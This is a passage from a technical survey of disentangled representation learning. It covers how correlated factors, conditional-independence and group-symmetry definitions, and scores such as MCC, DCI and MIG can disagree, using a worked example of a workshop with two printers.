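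Locatello and colleagues also tested the popular claim that disentangled codes let a later program learn from fewer examples. The program's task was to recover the true factors from the codes. For each model, they divided the accuracy of a classifier trained on 100 examples by its accuracy when trained on 10,000, so a ratio near 1 meant that few examples sufficed. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. On some data sets they did have higher accuracy, but this could be because the scores partly measure how much information the codes contain. The researchers warn against reading too much into the negative result. Their models seldom disentangled the factors reliably, so the experiment is little evidence of what a well-disentangled representation could do. They also did not examine other possible benefits, such as fairness or ease of interpretation.

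### When the factors are correlated

So far the factors themselves have been independent. In the workshop with two printers they are not, because 82 per cent of cubes are red and 82 per cent of balls are blue. As before, let s be 1 for a cube and −1 for a ball, and let c be 1 for red and −1 for blue. An encoder that outputs s and c separates shape from colour perfectly, but its codes have a total correlation of 0.32 bits, so a penalty on total correlation counts against it.

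Another encoder, which outputs s and the product s × c, avoids the penalty entirely. The product is 1 for red cubes and blue balls and −1 for the two rarer combinations. It is independent of shape because it is 1 for 82 per cent of cubes and 82 per cent of balls. As with the earlier pair c and s × c, the codes lose no information. But the second code records whether an object has the usual colour for its shape, so it changes whenever either shape or colour changes alone. The independence criterion therefore rates this encoder above one that outputs shape and colour separately, even though its second code mixes the two factors.

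The same preference appears when a model generates images by drawing each code independently at its real frequency. If the codes are s and c, a quarter of the generated objects are red balls, whereas the real proportion is 9 per cent. If the codes are s and s × c, the model makes red balls 0.5 × 0.18 = 9 per cent of the time, which matches the real proportion. Träuble and colleagues proved a general version for continuous factors. If the factors are correlated, the model's prior is independent, and a smooth reversible map connects the two distributions, then the model can match the data perfectly only if its codes are entangled.

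To see how far this affects real training, they altered standard data sets so that two factors rose and fell together. They plotted one factor against the other and sampled mostly from a band around the diagonal. The width of the band, σ, was 0.2, 0.4 or 0.7 of the factors' range, with narrower bands giving stronger correlation. For each altered data set they trained 180 models, using the same six methods as Locatello and colleagues with six penalty strengths and five seeds. The unsupervised part came to 2,880 models, out of 4,260 in the whole study. They then measured how hard it was to separate the two factors in the codes, with higher numbers meaning more entanglement:

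| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object size and viewing angle (Shapes3D) | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Orientation and horizontal position (dSprites) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Two movements of a robot arm (MPI3D) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

On Shapes3D, pairs that the researchers had left uncorrelated typically scored 0.08 or 0.09, so the strongest correlation raised entanglement about fourfold. Entanglement also rose on the other two data sets, but much less. Träuble and colleagues conclude that the methods can handle weak correlations but not strong ones. Chen and colleagues had found more encouraging results in an earlier, smaller test. They sampled two pose factors of synthetic faces with moderate bias, making the most common combination four times as likely as the rarest. β-TCVAE could still separate the factors, though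 less often than without the bias.

In the best-scoring Shapes3D model at σ = 0.2, one code changed size and angle together, along the diagonal of the training data, and another changed them in the perpendicular direction. This resembles the rotation by 45 degrees. The model could still rebuild images with combinations of size and angle that had never occurred in training, and the codes for these images extended the slanted grid formed by the codes for familiar ones. With labels for 100 images, a linear correction reduced the average entanglement of the pair across the 180 models from 0.38 to 0.17. At σ = 0.4 it fell from 0.26 to 0.10, close to the level of uncorrelated pairs. Training on pairs of images that differed in only one factor often removed the entanglement altogether.

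Träuble and colleagues argue that a model should not just reproduce the correlations in its data, because conditions change and because people may want to imagine someone's feet growing while their height stays the same. Correlated codes can also cause unfair decisions if one of the factors is a protected attribute such as sex. In the workshop, once the owner scraps printer B, most balls are red, so s × c is no longer independent of shape, but codes for shape and colour keep their meaning.

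### Independence once the factor is known

Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, also define disentanglement in terms of information, but they require a different kind of independence. A code for a fruit's shape will inevitably contain some information about its colour, because most banana-shaped things are yellow. Almudévar and Ortega therefore ask whether the code contains any information about colour beyond what the shape already implies.

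Let Zⱼ be the code intended for factor Yᵢ, X the image, Z the whole representation and N the nuisances. The conditional mutual information I(A; B | C) is the information that A gives about B when C is already known. Their four conditions are:

| Condition | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Factors-invariance | I(Zⱼ; other factors \| Yᵢ) = 0 | Given its own factor, the code adds nothing about the others |
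| Nuisances-invariance | I(Zⱼ; N \| Yᵢ) = 0 | Given its own factor, the code adds nothing about nuisances |
| Representations-invariance | I(Yᵢ; other codes \| Zⱼ) = 0 | Given this code, the other codes add nothing about the factor |
| Explicitness | I(Yᵢ; X \| Z) = 0 | Given all the codes, the image adds nothing about the factor |

Almudévar and Ortega combine these into two requirements. A code Zⱼ is minimal if it contains no information about the image X beyond what the factor Yᵢ provides, I(Zⱼ; X | Yᵢ) = 0. Minimality guarantees both factors-invariance and nuisances-invariance. A code is sufficient if it contains all the information the image has about the factor, I(Yᵢ; X | Zⱼ) = 0. Sufficiency is equivalent to representations-invariance and explicitness together.

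Factors-invariance gives the intuitive answer in the workshop. The code s carries 0.32 bits of information about colour, so it would fail Ridgeway and Mozer's version of modularity. It passes factors-invariance because once we know that an object is a cube, learning that s = 1 tells us nothing new, so I(s; colour | shape) = 0. If we use s × c as the code for colour, it fails, because once we know that an object is red, s × c reveals whether it is a cube or a ball, which is worth 0.68 bits. Total correlation would instead favour the encoder that uses s × c and penalise the other.

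Checking these conditions requires labels for the true factors, so they can help judge a representation but can't help find the factors in unlabelled images. Almudévar and Ortega estimate the information by sorting values into bins. Ordinary training cannot optimise the resulting measure directly, and it becomes impractical for factors with many dimensions.

The result still depends on how often each combination of shape and colour occurs. Suppose an encoder wrongly stores colour in the code meant for shape. If shape and colour were independent, this code would carry 1 bit about colour once the shape was known. With the two printers it carries 0.68 bits, and in a workshop that made only red cubes and blue balls it would carry none and satisfy all four conditions. Almudévar and Ortega accept that a mixed code should score better as the factors become more dependent, because the extra factor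 then adds less information. But the encoder is the same in each case, and it would encode a red ball as a cube. The code fails Zhang and Sugiyama's functional definition of modularity however rare red balls and blue cubes are, as long as both can occur.

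## Disentanglement as symmetry

In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins and colleagues base their definition on the changes an object can undergo, such as being moved or recoloured, rather than on probabilities. Each change alters some properties and preserves others. They took the idea from physics, where a symmetry is a transformation that leaves something unchanged. Roughly, a representation is disentangled in this sense if each independent kind of change affects a separate part of it.

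### Groups and the three conditions

Suppose an object stands on a row of N squares, and reappears at one end when it steps off the other. The moves "go k squares to the right", with k from 0 to N − 1, form a group. This means that any two of them in succession amount to another move in the set, that one of them changes nothing, and that each has an inverse that undoes it. Going N − k squares to the right undoes going k squares, because together they take the object once round. (The formal definition also requires associativity, which always holds when transformations follow one another.)

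An action of the group specifies the state g · w that each transformation g produces from each world state w. The same group can act on different things. For example, the group of N steps that wrap around can act on positions in a row or hues on a colour circle.

A direct product G = G₁ × G₂ combines two groups into one whose elements are pairs (g₁, g₂), multiplied component by component. A transformation from G₁ and one from G₂ therefore give the same result in either order. *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (2022) illustrates this with position and size, since moving an object and then enlarging it has the same result as enlarging it and then moving it.

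Let f be the map from a world state to its representation, which consists of the process that makes the image followed by the encoder. The map is equivariant if

f(g · w) = g · f(w)

for every transformation g and every state w. In other words, changing the world and then encoding it gives the same codes as encoding it first and then making the corresponding change to the codes. A representation is disentangled relative to a decomposition G = G₁ × … × Gₙ if it meets three conditions:

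1. The group acts on the representations as well as on the world states.
2. The map f is equivariant between these two actions.
3. The representation splits into codes Z₁ to Zₙ such that each Gᵢ affects only Zᵢ.

The stricter, linear version also requires each transformation to multiply the codes by a fixed matrix. Higgins and colleagues expect that an agent could then learn to predict the effects of its moves more efficiently.

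The three conditions do not guarantee that the codes contain any information. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, prove that an encoder with a constant output meets all of them, even in the linear version and for every decomposition. This works because every transformation can be defined to leave the output unchanged. The definition must therefore also require that different states get different codes, much as modularity needs explicitness.

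### The grid world

The main example of Higgins and colleagues is an object on a grid with N columns, N rows and N possible hues. The object can step right or left, step up or down, and change hue one step at a time, and all three cycles wrap around. There are N³ states (x, y, c), and the group is a product Gₓ × G_y × G_c of three cycles. Their linear representation consists of three complex numbers:

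f(x, y, c) = (e^(2πix/N), e^(2πiy/N), e^(2πic/N))

The number e^(iθ) is the point at angle θ on a circle of radius 1, so the first code places the N columns at equal distances around a circle. Moving one square to the right gives

f(x + 1, y, c) = (e^(2πi/N) × e^(2πix/N), e^(2πiy/N), e^(2πic/N))

A step to the right multiplies the first code by the constant e^(2πi/N) and leaves the other two unchanged. With N = 4, the constant is i, and the four columns have the codes 1, i, −1 and −i. A step to the right from the last column gives −i × i = 1, the code of the first column, so the wrap-around works. The same calculation applies to vertical moves and hue changes.

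In real numbers, each code is a cosine and a sine, and each step rotates this pair by 360/N degrees. Using x, y and c themselves as codes would meet the ordinary definition, which allows any rule for the action on a code, such as "add one, but go from N − 1 back to 0", but it would not meet the linear one. If a code is a single real number, a linear step must multiply it by some fixed number a. N steps lead back to the start, so aᴺ must be 1 unless the code is zero, and a must therefore be 1 or −1. The code then takes at most two values, so a cycle of more than two positions needs two real numbers. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues likewise use four real dimensions for a grid with two cycles and no colour.

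The symmetry definition helps with the dispute about compactness because it allows a code to have several dimensions, and its linear version sometimes requires them. But a trained network may not learn them. When Higgins and colleagues trained a VAE on pictures of the grid world, it learned codes roughly proportional to x, y and c. Each kind of move affected its own code, but the codes did not wrap around.

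### Rotations in three dimensions

Under the symmetry definition, no representation can separate an object's rotations about three axes, even though they seem a natural way to describe its orientation. This is because the order of the rotations matters. For example, a quarter turn about the east–west axis can lay an upright arrow down pointing south. A quarter turn about the north–south axis then doesn't change its direction, because the arrow already lies along that axis. In the opposite order, the turn about the north–south axis lays the arrow down pointing east, say, and the other turn then leaves it pointing east rather than south.

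The result of rotating an object about two different axes can depend on the order of the rotations. Transformations from different parts of a direct product always give the same result in either order, so these rotations cannot belong to different parts. Higgins and colleagues conclude that rotations about all three axes must share one code. That code can still be separate from the code for colour, because turning an object and recolouring it do not affect each other.

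They acknowledge that this may conflict with earlier intuitions about modularity. Three angles can specify an orientation, and someone who chose these angles as factors could call an encoder modular if it gave each angle its own code. But a turn about a fixed axis will often change more than one angle. The two definitions disagree because modularity takes the list of factors as given, while the symmetry definition also restricts which lists are acceptable.

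### The choice of decomposition

A group that splits may do so in several ways. In the grid world, one can treat all movements as a single group and separate only position from colour. A representation with one code for position and another for colour is disentangled relative to this decomposition, and the axes inside the position code may point in any direction. If a step to the right changes both coordinates of the position code, the same representation is entangled relative to the finer decomposition into horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes. Which decomposition is more useful depends on the task.

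Sometimes a single cycle splits further. If there are six hues, numbered 0 to 5, one can record each hue by its remainders after division by 2 and by 3. Moving three steps along the cycle changes only the first remainder, and moving four steps changes only the second. The two remainders identify the hue, so the pair is a disentangled representation of colour, although few people would find it helpful. (Higgins and colleagues give N = 4 as an example of such a split, but a cycle of four does not divide into two cycles of two. Repeating any move twice in a pair of two-cycles leads back to the start, while a single step on a four-cycle takes four repetitions.)

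A decomposition can also mix properties that people regard as separate. In the workshop, suppose one transformation exchanges cubes and balls and another exchanges red and blue. They generate a group that acts on the four kinds of object. This group is the product of "swap shape" and "swap colour", but it is also the product of "swap both" and "swap colour". The encoder that did better on the independence criterion outputs s and s × c. Swapping both properties changes only s, and swapping the colour changes only s × c. The encoder is therefore disentangled relative to the second decomposition but entangled relative to the first.

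Higgins and colleagues are aware of this problem. They assume that the structure of the world makes some decompositions natural, and regard one that mixes position with colour as possible but unnatural. Their definition takes a useful decomposition as given and provides no way to find one, so the problem of choosing factors becomes one of choosing a decomposition. They suggest that an agent could discover a useful decomposition by acting in the world, for instance by using gravity to distinguish vertical from horizontal movement.

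### Changes that cannot be undone

Every transformation in a group has an inverse, but many changes cannot be undone, such as an agent eating a piece of food. Dean, Alonso and Mondragón (2023), in *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world*, worked out when an agent's actions form a group that acts on the world. Every action must be possible in every state, and each must have a single inverse that undoes it from every state.

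Small obstacles are enough to break the second condition. Dean and colleagues took a two-by-two grid that wraps around, on which an agent can move up, down, left and right. Sequences of moves have only four different effects on this grid, and these effects form a group. The researchers then put a wall between the two squares of one row and let a blocked move leave the agent where it was. In that row, moving right now leaves the agent on the left square whether it started there and was blocked or started on the right square and wrapped around. No single move can undo "right", because the correct reversal depends on where the agent started. The wall raises the number of different effects from 4 to 26. In another small world, with one piece of food on a circular track, the number is 64.

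The equation f(g · w) = g · f(w) does not use inverses, so Dean and colleagues could extend equivariance and the splitting into codes to actions that do not form a group. Zhang and Sugiyama allow the same extension. Neither work provides a learning method, and Dean and colleagues do not establish when reversible and irreversible actions can have separate codes. They also assume that the agent sees the whole state and that only its own actions change the world.

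Some changes are reversible in principle but occur only over part of their range. For example, photographs show cars from many angles but seldom upside down. *RECON* (2025) notes that real symmetries are often partial in this way, unknown in advance, or different between instances.

### Learning from still images or from observed changes

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues argue that still images are not enough to learn a representation of this kind. Suppose an object can be red, green or blue. In one world, successive steps along the colour cycle take it from red to green to blue, and in another they take it from red to blue to green. Both worlds can produce the same images, so a learner cannot tell from the images alone what a step does. It can find out from transitions, each consisting of an image, an action and the next image.

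This argument concerns the action on the codes more than the encoder. An encoder that gives colour its own code, with a different value for each hue, meets the ordinary definition in both worlds if it is paired with the right action. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues did much the same in one experiment. They trained a VAE on still images of a grid, then used transitions to learn how each move changed its codes. But still images also do not determine which changes belong together. The four kinds of object in the workshop look the same whether we treat "swap shape" or "swap both" as a basic change.

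Training on transitions doesn't necessarily settle that question either. In a second experiment, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues trained a VAE on 15,000 transitions to learn the linear representation of a grid with two cycles. Each of the four moves had its own matrix, and the network learned to predict the next codes by multiplying the current ones by the move's matrix. The learned matrices were very close to the ideal rotations. However, the researchers had fixed in advance which half of the codes each matrix could change. When they removed this restriction, the network still learned a linear action, but it no longer separated horizontal from vertical position.

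Other methods also rely on advance knowledge. *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues, 2020) found that most common VAE methods do not learn linear disentangled representations. The paper's own method learned them with labels for only some of the transformations, but it must be given the group, its decomposition and suitable matrices. *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space* (2025) uses transitions and specifies which coordinates each action must leave unchanged. *MIRROR* (2026) searches for symmetries in recorded robot observations and actions, but it also fixes the form of the group's action on the codes in advance.

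In *Homomorphism Autoencoder*, Keurti, Pan and colleagues (2022) assume less. Their network receives images and a scrambled signal for each action, without knowing what group the actions form or which of them belong together. It learns an encoder and a matrix for each signal. If it were trained only to predict the next representation, the encoder could give the same output for every image, with every matrix leaving that output unchanged. Keurti and colleagues therefore train the network to predict two steps ahead and rebuild the images from the predicted codes. They prove that this can yield an equivariant representation under certain assumptions, including that the actions come from a group. The proof covers the first two conditions of the definition. For the third, they add a penalty that favours matrices with many zeros, which encourages the representation to split into separate codes.

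Yang, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Building A Group-based Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement Framework*, tried to learn disentangled representations from still images alone. They assume that each factor is a cycle of n steps. During training, the network shifts a code by one step, decodes the result into an image and encodes that image again. Extra penalties encourage shifts of different codes to give the same result in either order, and n shifts of one code to lead back to the start. In tests with 1,800 models on five data sets, this raised the average disentanglement scores of existing VAE methods and made the scores vary less.

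Yang and colleagues prove that three conditions together would guarantee disentanglement, but one of them refers to the hidden world states. They replace it with a weaker condition based on low total correlation, and concede that the identifiability problem remains unsolved. Their extra penalties alone cannot select the natural decomposition. In the workshop, "swap both" and "swap colour" give the same result in either order, and doing either one twice restores the starting state, as with "swap shape" and "swap colour".

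Another way to use unlabelled data is to make assumptions about the symmetries. *SymmetryLens* (2024) assumes that a symmetry acts locally and preserves the probability density of the data, and recovers symmetries from data with up to 33 dimensions, far fewer than the pixels in a typical image. The density assumption makes the result depend on frequencies again. With the two printers, swapping both shape and colour preserves the frequencies, because red cubes and blue balls each make up 41 per cent of the objects and the other two kinds 9 per cent each. Swapping only the shape or only the colour would exchange 41 per cent with 9 per cent. A method that accepted only frequency-preserving changes would therefore find the mixed transformation and reject both natural ones.

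## Scores for disentanglement and what they assume

To compare networks, researchers usually give each one a score between 0 and 1. Every such score implicitly defines disentanglement, because its formula determines which encoders get a 1. For example, a score that pairs each factor with a single code requires compactness, while a score that only tests how well a program can recover the factors ignores modularity. Nearly all scores require data with known factors.

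### Three common scores

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) comes from research on independent component analysis. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces its use to a 2016 paper by Hyvärinen and Morioka, and *ICE-BeeM* (2020) sets out the calculation. It starts from the factor values and the codes for the same set of images, and has three steps:

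1. Correlate every factor with every code, ignoring the sign.
2. Find the one-to-one pairing of factors and codes with the largest total correlation.
3. Average the correlations of the chosen pairs.

An MCC of 1 means that each paired code is a copy of its factor, apart from its scale, sign and zero point. Lower values are harder to interpret. For the balls whose size and brightness vary independently, rotating the codes by 45 degrees gives every factor a correlation of 0.71 with every code. The MCC is then 0.71, even though each code mixes size and brightness equally.

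Some researchers change the first step. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) uses rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the values, so a code that stores the cube of a factor still scores 1. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses the name MCC for a rather different calculation, in which a small network predicts each factor from each code separately and the score is the average of the best results for each factor. This calculation doesn't require a one-to-one pairing, so the same code can be the best predictor of several factors.

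The DCI scores of Eastwood and Williams measure disentanglement (modularity), completeness (compactness) and informativeness separately. The evaluator first trains a probe, a program that predicts the factors from all the codes. It is usually either a lasso, which is a linear regression that pushes small weights to zero, or a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The probe yields a table of importances Rᵢⱼ, which measure how much code i contributes to predicting factor j. Dividing the importances of code i by their sum gives shares pᵢⱼ. With K factors, the code's disentanglement score is one minus the entropy of these shares:

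Dᵢ = 1 − Hᵢ, where Hᵢ = −Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log_K pᵢⱼ

Suppose there are two factors and a code has importance 0.9 for shape and 0.1 for colour. Then

H = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

and the code scores 1 − 0.469 = 0.53. A code that matters for only one factor scores 1, and a code that matters equally for all of them scores 0. The result depends on how many factors the evaluator lists. If the list had eight more factors, all irrelevant to this code, the base of the logarithm would be 10 instead of 2, and the same code would score 0.86.

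The overall disentanglement score averages the codes' scores, weighted by importance so that unused codes don't count. Completeness applies the same entropy formula to each factor's importances across the codes. Informativeness measures how accurately the probe predicts the factors. Eastwood and colleagues point out that an equal linear mixture of the factors gets the worst possible disentanglement score, 0, although a linear probe recovers the factors perfectly. The rotation with an MCC of 0.71 is such a mixture.

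Chen and colleagues proposed the mutual information gap (MIG) because they found scores based on classifiers too dependent on arbitrary settings. For each factor v, one calculates how much information each code carries about it, takes the difference between the two highest values, and divides by the factor's entropy H(v):

gap for v = (highest I(z; v) − second-highest I(z; v)) / H(v)

The MIG is the average gap over all factors. It equals 1 if each factor has one code that determines it and no other code carries information about it. Chen and colleagues subtract the second-highest value to penalise rotations and needless copies.

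The same encoder can score 1 under one of these definitions and 0 under another. Suppose that shape s and colour c are independent and take the values 1 and −1, and that the encoder has two codes, the first equal to 2s + c and the second always 0. The first code is 3 for a red cube, 1 for a blue cube, −1 for a red ball and −3 for a blue ball, so it determines both factors. The MIG is 1, because the second code carries no information about either factor. DCI completeness is also 1, but DCI disentanglement is 0, because the only useful code matters equally for both factors. The calculation in *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* would also give 1 if its small networks learn to read the four values.

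### Three families of scores and where they disagree

Carbonneau and colleagues, in *Measuring Disentanglement*, sort the scores into three families by how they work. Predictor-based scores, such as DCI, train a program to predict the factors and then inspect it. Information-based scores, such as the MIG, estimate how much information the codes and factors share. Intervention-based scores compare groups of images in which some factors are held fixed. The FactorVAE score, for example, uses groups of images that share the value of one factor and finds the code that varies least within each group. It is high if the identity of this code reliably reveals which factor was fixed. (Scores that draw on a causal model belong with the causal definitions.)

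Carbonneau and colleagues trained β-VAE with 36 combinations of penalty strength and number of codes on each of two image data sets, Cars3D and SmallNORB. They ranked the 36 networks by each score. The rankings often agreed only weakly, and some pairs of scores ranked the networks in roughly opposite orders. People using different scores would therefore have picked different networks, sometimes even when the scores were meant to measure the same property.

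The disagreement can also change which method looks best. In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), DIP-VAE-II had the highest DCI disentanglement (0.867) and FactorVAE score (0.996) on 3DShapes, but β-VAE had the highest MIG, at only 0.169. Some researchers respond by reporting several scores. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) uses DCI disentanglement, the FactorVAE score and the MIG, one from each family.

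Nobody knows the right score for a trained network, so Carbonneau and colleagues also wrote codes directly as formulas of known factors, which let them change one property at a time. They found that each family of scores had its own weaknesses.

Intervention-based scores penalised mixing too little. When each code was an equal mixture of two neighbouring factors, the score introduced with β-VAE was still a perfect 1. It relies on a classifier that predicts which factor was fixed, and the classifier could identify each factor from the pair of codes that changed least.

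Some information-based scores had the opposite problem. They fell to 0 as soon as a code depended on two factors, so they could not distinguish such a code from one that depended on all eight factors in the test. DCI can, because it gives 0.67 to a code that matters equally for two of the eight factors. The MIG also gave 0 to an encoder that stored each of four angles as a cosine and a sine. With a random forest as the probe, DCI rated this encoder 1.0 for modularity and 0.7 for compactness, which matches the intended meaning of the two properties.

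DCI scores depend on the choice of probe. When every factor had two identical codes, the lasso used only one, so DCI wrongly gave a perfect score for compactness. When the codes were pure noise, the lasso still found a few accidental links, and disentanglement and completeness both came out above 0.3. These two scores mean little unless informativeness is also high. Carbonneau and colleagues nevertheless judged DCI with a random forest the best all-round choice, although it was the slowest score they tested and needs careful tuning.

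They also criticise existing scores for penalising a rotated representation, which they think still keeps the factors independent. Chen and colleagues designed their score to penalise rotation. This is the earlier dispute about whether codes should line up with single neurons, and comparing scores cannot settle it.

*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* describes two further ways an entangled model can score highly, first in toy examples and then in practice. It also tests six existing models on new combinations of familiar factors, where they generally did poorly. Most scores correlated with performance on this task, to varying degrees.

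### Encoders with known answers

In research on identifiability, scores have another use: checking whether a trained network has recovered the factors as a theorem promised. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, investigated whether the scores can support such conclusions. They reviewed 62 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 on causal representation learning and nonlinear independent component analysis. Of these, 25 relied on MCC, nine on R² and two on DCI. (R² is the share of the factors' variance that a probe can explain from the codes.)

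Joshi and colleagues did not train any encoders. They wrote nine types of encoder as formulas, so they knew in advance what each had preserved or mixed. Some rescaled each factor separately, some mixed the factors linearly, some dropped factors or had more codes than factors, and one produced random numbers. The researchers combined these encoders with four kinds of factors:

- independent factors
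- correlated factors, each of which still varies partly on its own
- factors of which one is a function of another, such as its cube
- factors of which one depends on several others jointly.

One paper concludes that MCC, R² and DCI disentanglement are reliable if the factors are independent, there are as many codes as factors, and the sample is large enough. It reports several failures outside these conditions.

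MCC can be high for entangled codes simply because the factors are correlated. In one of the paper's examples, two factors have equal variance and correlation ρ, and two codes both store their sum. Each factor then has a correlation of √((1 + ρ)/2) with each code, so the MCC is 0.71 if the factors are independent but 0.97 if ρ = 0.9. In both cases the two codes are identical to each other, so no probe could recover the two factors from them.

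The MIG has a different problem, since correlation lowers the score of a perfect encoder. With five or more factors, Joshi and colleagues found that it fell from about 0.8 for independent factors to about 0.2 at a correlation of 0.99. The workshop with two printers shows why. An encoder that outputs s and c has one code that carries 1 bit about shape, but its colour code also carries 0.32 bits about shape, so the gap is only 0.68. The formulas give these scores for three of the encoders discussed earlier:

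| Codes | MIG, independent factors | MIG, two printers | MCC, independent factors | MCC, two printers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s and c | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| s and s × c | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rotation by 45 degrees | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The MIG separates the three encoders clearly when shape and colour are independent, but it hardly distinguishes them with the two printers. This difficulty led Almudévar and Ortega to measure only the information a code adds once its own factor is known. MCC does better here, and the correlation between shape and colour even lowers its value for the rotation, because one of the rotated codes stores the difference between the two factors. That difference is zero for 82 per cent of the objects, so it correlates only weakly with either factor.

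DCI disentanglement was less sensitive to correlation, but it fell almost to 0 for linear mixtures. Joshi and colleagues count this as a false negative, because a mixture that preserves every factor then scores about the same as an encoder that has lost them. Someone who wants separate codes could reply that a mixture should score low, and that the informativeness score is meant to detect lost factors.

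If there are ten independent factors and the encoder keeps only one, MCC is still 1, because it averages over matched pairs and there is only one code to match. R² is about 0.1, because the other nine factors are lost.

Joshi and colleagues prove that the DCI disentanglement score approaches 1 as the sample grows, no matter how many factors are missing, because a factor that no code predicts has zero importance and drops out of the average. But in their experiment with independent factors, the score declined steadily as they removed factors. The result can depend on the exact formula. Eastwood and colleagues rescale the importances so that they add up to 1 for each factor, even if the predictions are useless. If only one code survives, it then has importance 1 for all ten factors, and the score is 0 instead of 1.

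Dropping a factor does no harm if the remaining codes determine it. When one factor was the cube of another, R² and DCI disentanglement correctly stayed close to 1 after the encoder dropped it. None of the scores accounted for redundancy when a factor depended on two others jointly.

**More codes than factors.** If an encoder spreads each factor over several codes, none of which is enough alone, scores that pair codes and factors one-to-one, such as MCC, underrate the encoder. MCC was about 0.85 when each factor had two codes, its sine and cosine, and about 0.65 when each had ten, although the codes still determined every factor. DCI disentanglement correctly stayed near 1. For linear mixtures, however, it misleadingly rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 codes per factor to 0.80 with ten, even though every code still mixed the factors.

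MCC can be high by chance when there are many codes and few samples. In a small sample, even random codes correlate with the factors, and MCC is based on the strongest of these correlations. Joshi and colleagues derive a rough lower limit for the resulting score, √(2 ln m / n), where m is the number of codes and n the number of samples. They report an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise with half as many codes as samples and equal numbers of codes and factors. R² stayed near 0 throughout this test, and DCI disentanglement was moderately inflated in small samples.

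They advise against trusting MCC when the number of codes exceeds a tenth of the number of samples. This threshold is only a rough guide, because the formula can give very different values at the same ratio. It gives 0.48 for ten codes and 20 samples, but 0.08 for 1,000 codes and 2,000 samples. The first value is also well below the 0.83 they observed, a gap they attribute to approximations that work poorly in small samples. They also suggest computing the score for a random encoder with the same numbers of codes, factors and samples, and reporting it alongside the real one, which is safer than relying on the threshold.

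The tests do not cover categorical factors, such as cube or ball, or encoders with random outputs, such as those of a VAE. Joshi and colleagues recommend R² for correlated factors, but R² measures explicitness, so a high value does not show whether the codes are separate.

### What a reported score can establish

Eastwood and colleagues prove that each code is an invertible function of a single factor if the scores for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness are all exactly 1 and there are as many codes as factors. The proof requires an invertible, differentiable probe and an importance measure that is zero only for codes the probe does not use. If the probe is also linear and all variables have the same scale, the codes equal the factors, apart from their order and signs. The theorem covers only perfect scores, so it cannot be used to work out how close an encoder with scores of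 0.9 is to this ideal.

An imperfect score is most useful for comparing encoders on the same data, with the same list of factors, similar numbers of codes and the same program. Even then, it measures only the property its formula defines. An MCC of 0.97 is strong evidence of separate codes if the factors are independent, the sample is large and no factors are missing, but it is weak evidence if the factors have a correlation of 0.9.

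Researchers can't compute these scores in the usual way when nobody knows the true factors. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* describes one substitute, which is to train the same method twice from different random starting points and calculate the MCC between the two sets of codes. A high value shows that the method gives reproducible results, but not that the codes match the factors, because two runs that both produced s and s × c would agree perfectly.

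## Why no single definition has won

Six years after β-VAE appeared, Zhang and Sugiyama (2023) observed in *Enriching Disentanglement* that disentanglement still had no universally agreed formal definition. Researchers have proposed several more definitions since. They disagree partly because they want different things from a representation, but some disagreement would remain even if they all had the same aim.

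### The data do not list their factors

All the definitions so far compare codes with factors, so people who disagree about the factors will also disagree about the encoder. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with an electrical circuit. A current I flows through a resistor with resistance R, the voltage across the resistor is V, and the surroundings have temperature T. Sensors can measure all four quantities separately, but two laws connect them:

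R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀))  V = I × R

R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀, and α measures how strongly the material's resistance changes with temperature. Suppose R₀ is 100 ohms at 20 °C and α is 0.004 per degree. At 45 °C the resistance is 110 ohms, and a current of 0.2 amperes gives 22 volts. The temperature and current determine the resistance and voltage, so the circuit has four variables but only two degrees of freedom.

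An encoder that outputs resistance (R) and voltage (V) is perfectly modular if those are the factors, but not if the factors are temperature (T) and current (I), because V depends on both. If all four count as factors, nobody can change just one of them, since warming the room changes R as well as T, and increasing the current changes V as well as I. Joshi and colleagues consider the full list and the shorter list (T, I) equally valid, at different levels of detail. The appropriate level depends on the task and cannot be determined from the representation alone.

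Requiring the shortest list would not help much, because (T, I), (R, V) and several other pairs are equally short. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* gives a similar example, the position of a ball on a field, which can be described by its coordinates (x, y) or by its distance and direction from a fixed point (r, θ). An encoder that outputs x and y is disentangled with respect to the first pair and entangled with respect to the second.

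Statistical independence sometimes favours one pair. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on a rectangular field, x and y are independent but r and θ are not, because the ball can be further away toward a corner. On a baseball outfield, which is roughly a slice of a ring around home plate, r and θ are independent instead. If x and y follow independent bell curves of equal width centred on the fixed point, r and θ are independent too, so independence favours neither pair.

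Even the number of factors is open to dispute. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, notes that disentanglement research usually assumes a representation has no more factors than dimensions, whereas the study's own method assumes it has more.

Except on artificial test sets, choosing the factors is therefore part of the problem, and more data of the same kind may not settle which ones to choose.

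### Different uses need different properties

No single property is enough, but a definition could require every desirable property at once. In the workshop with two printers, an encoder that outputs shape s and colour c suits anyone who wants to explain the codes, transfer a classifier from red objects to blue ones, or control a generated image.

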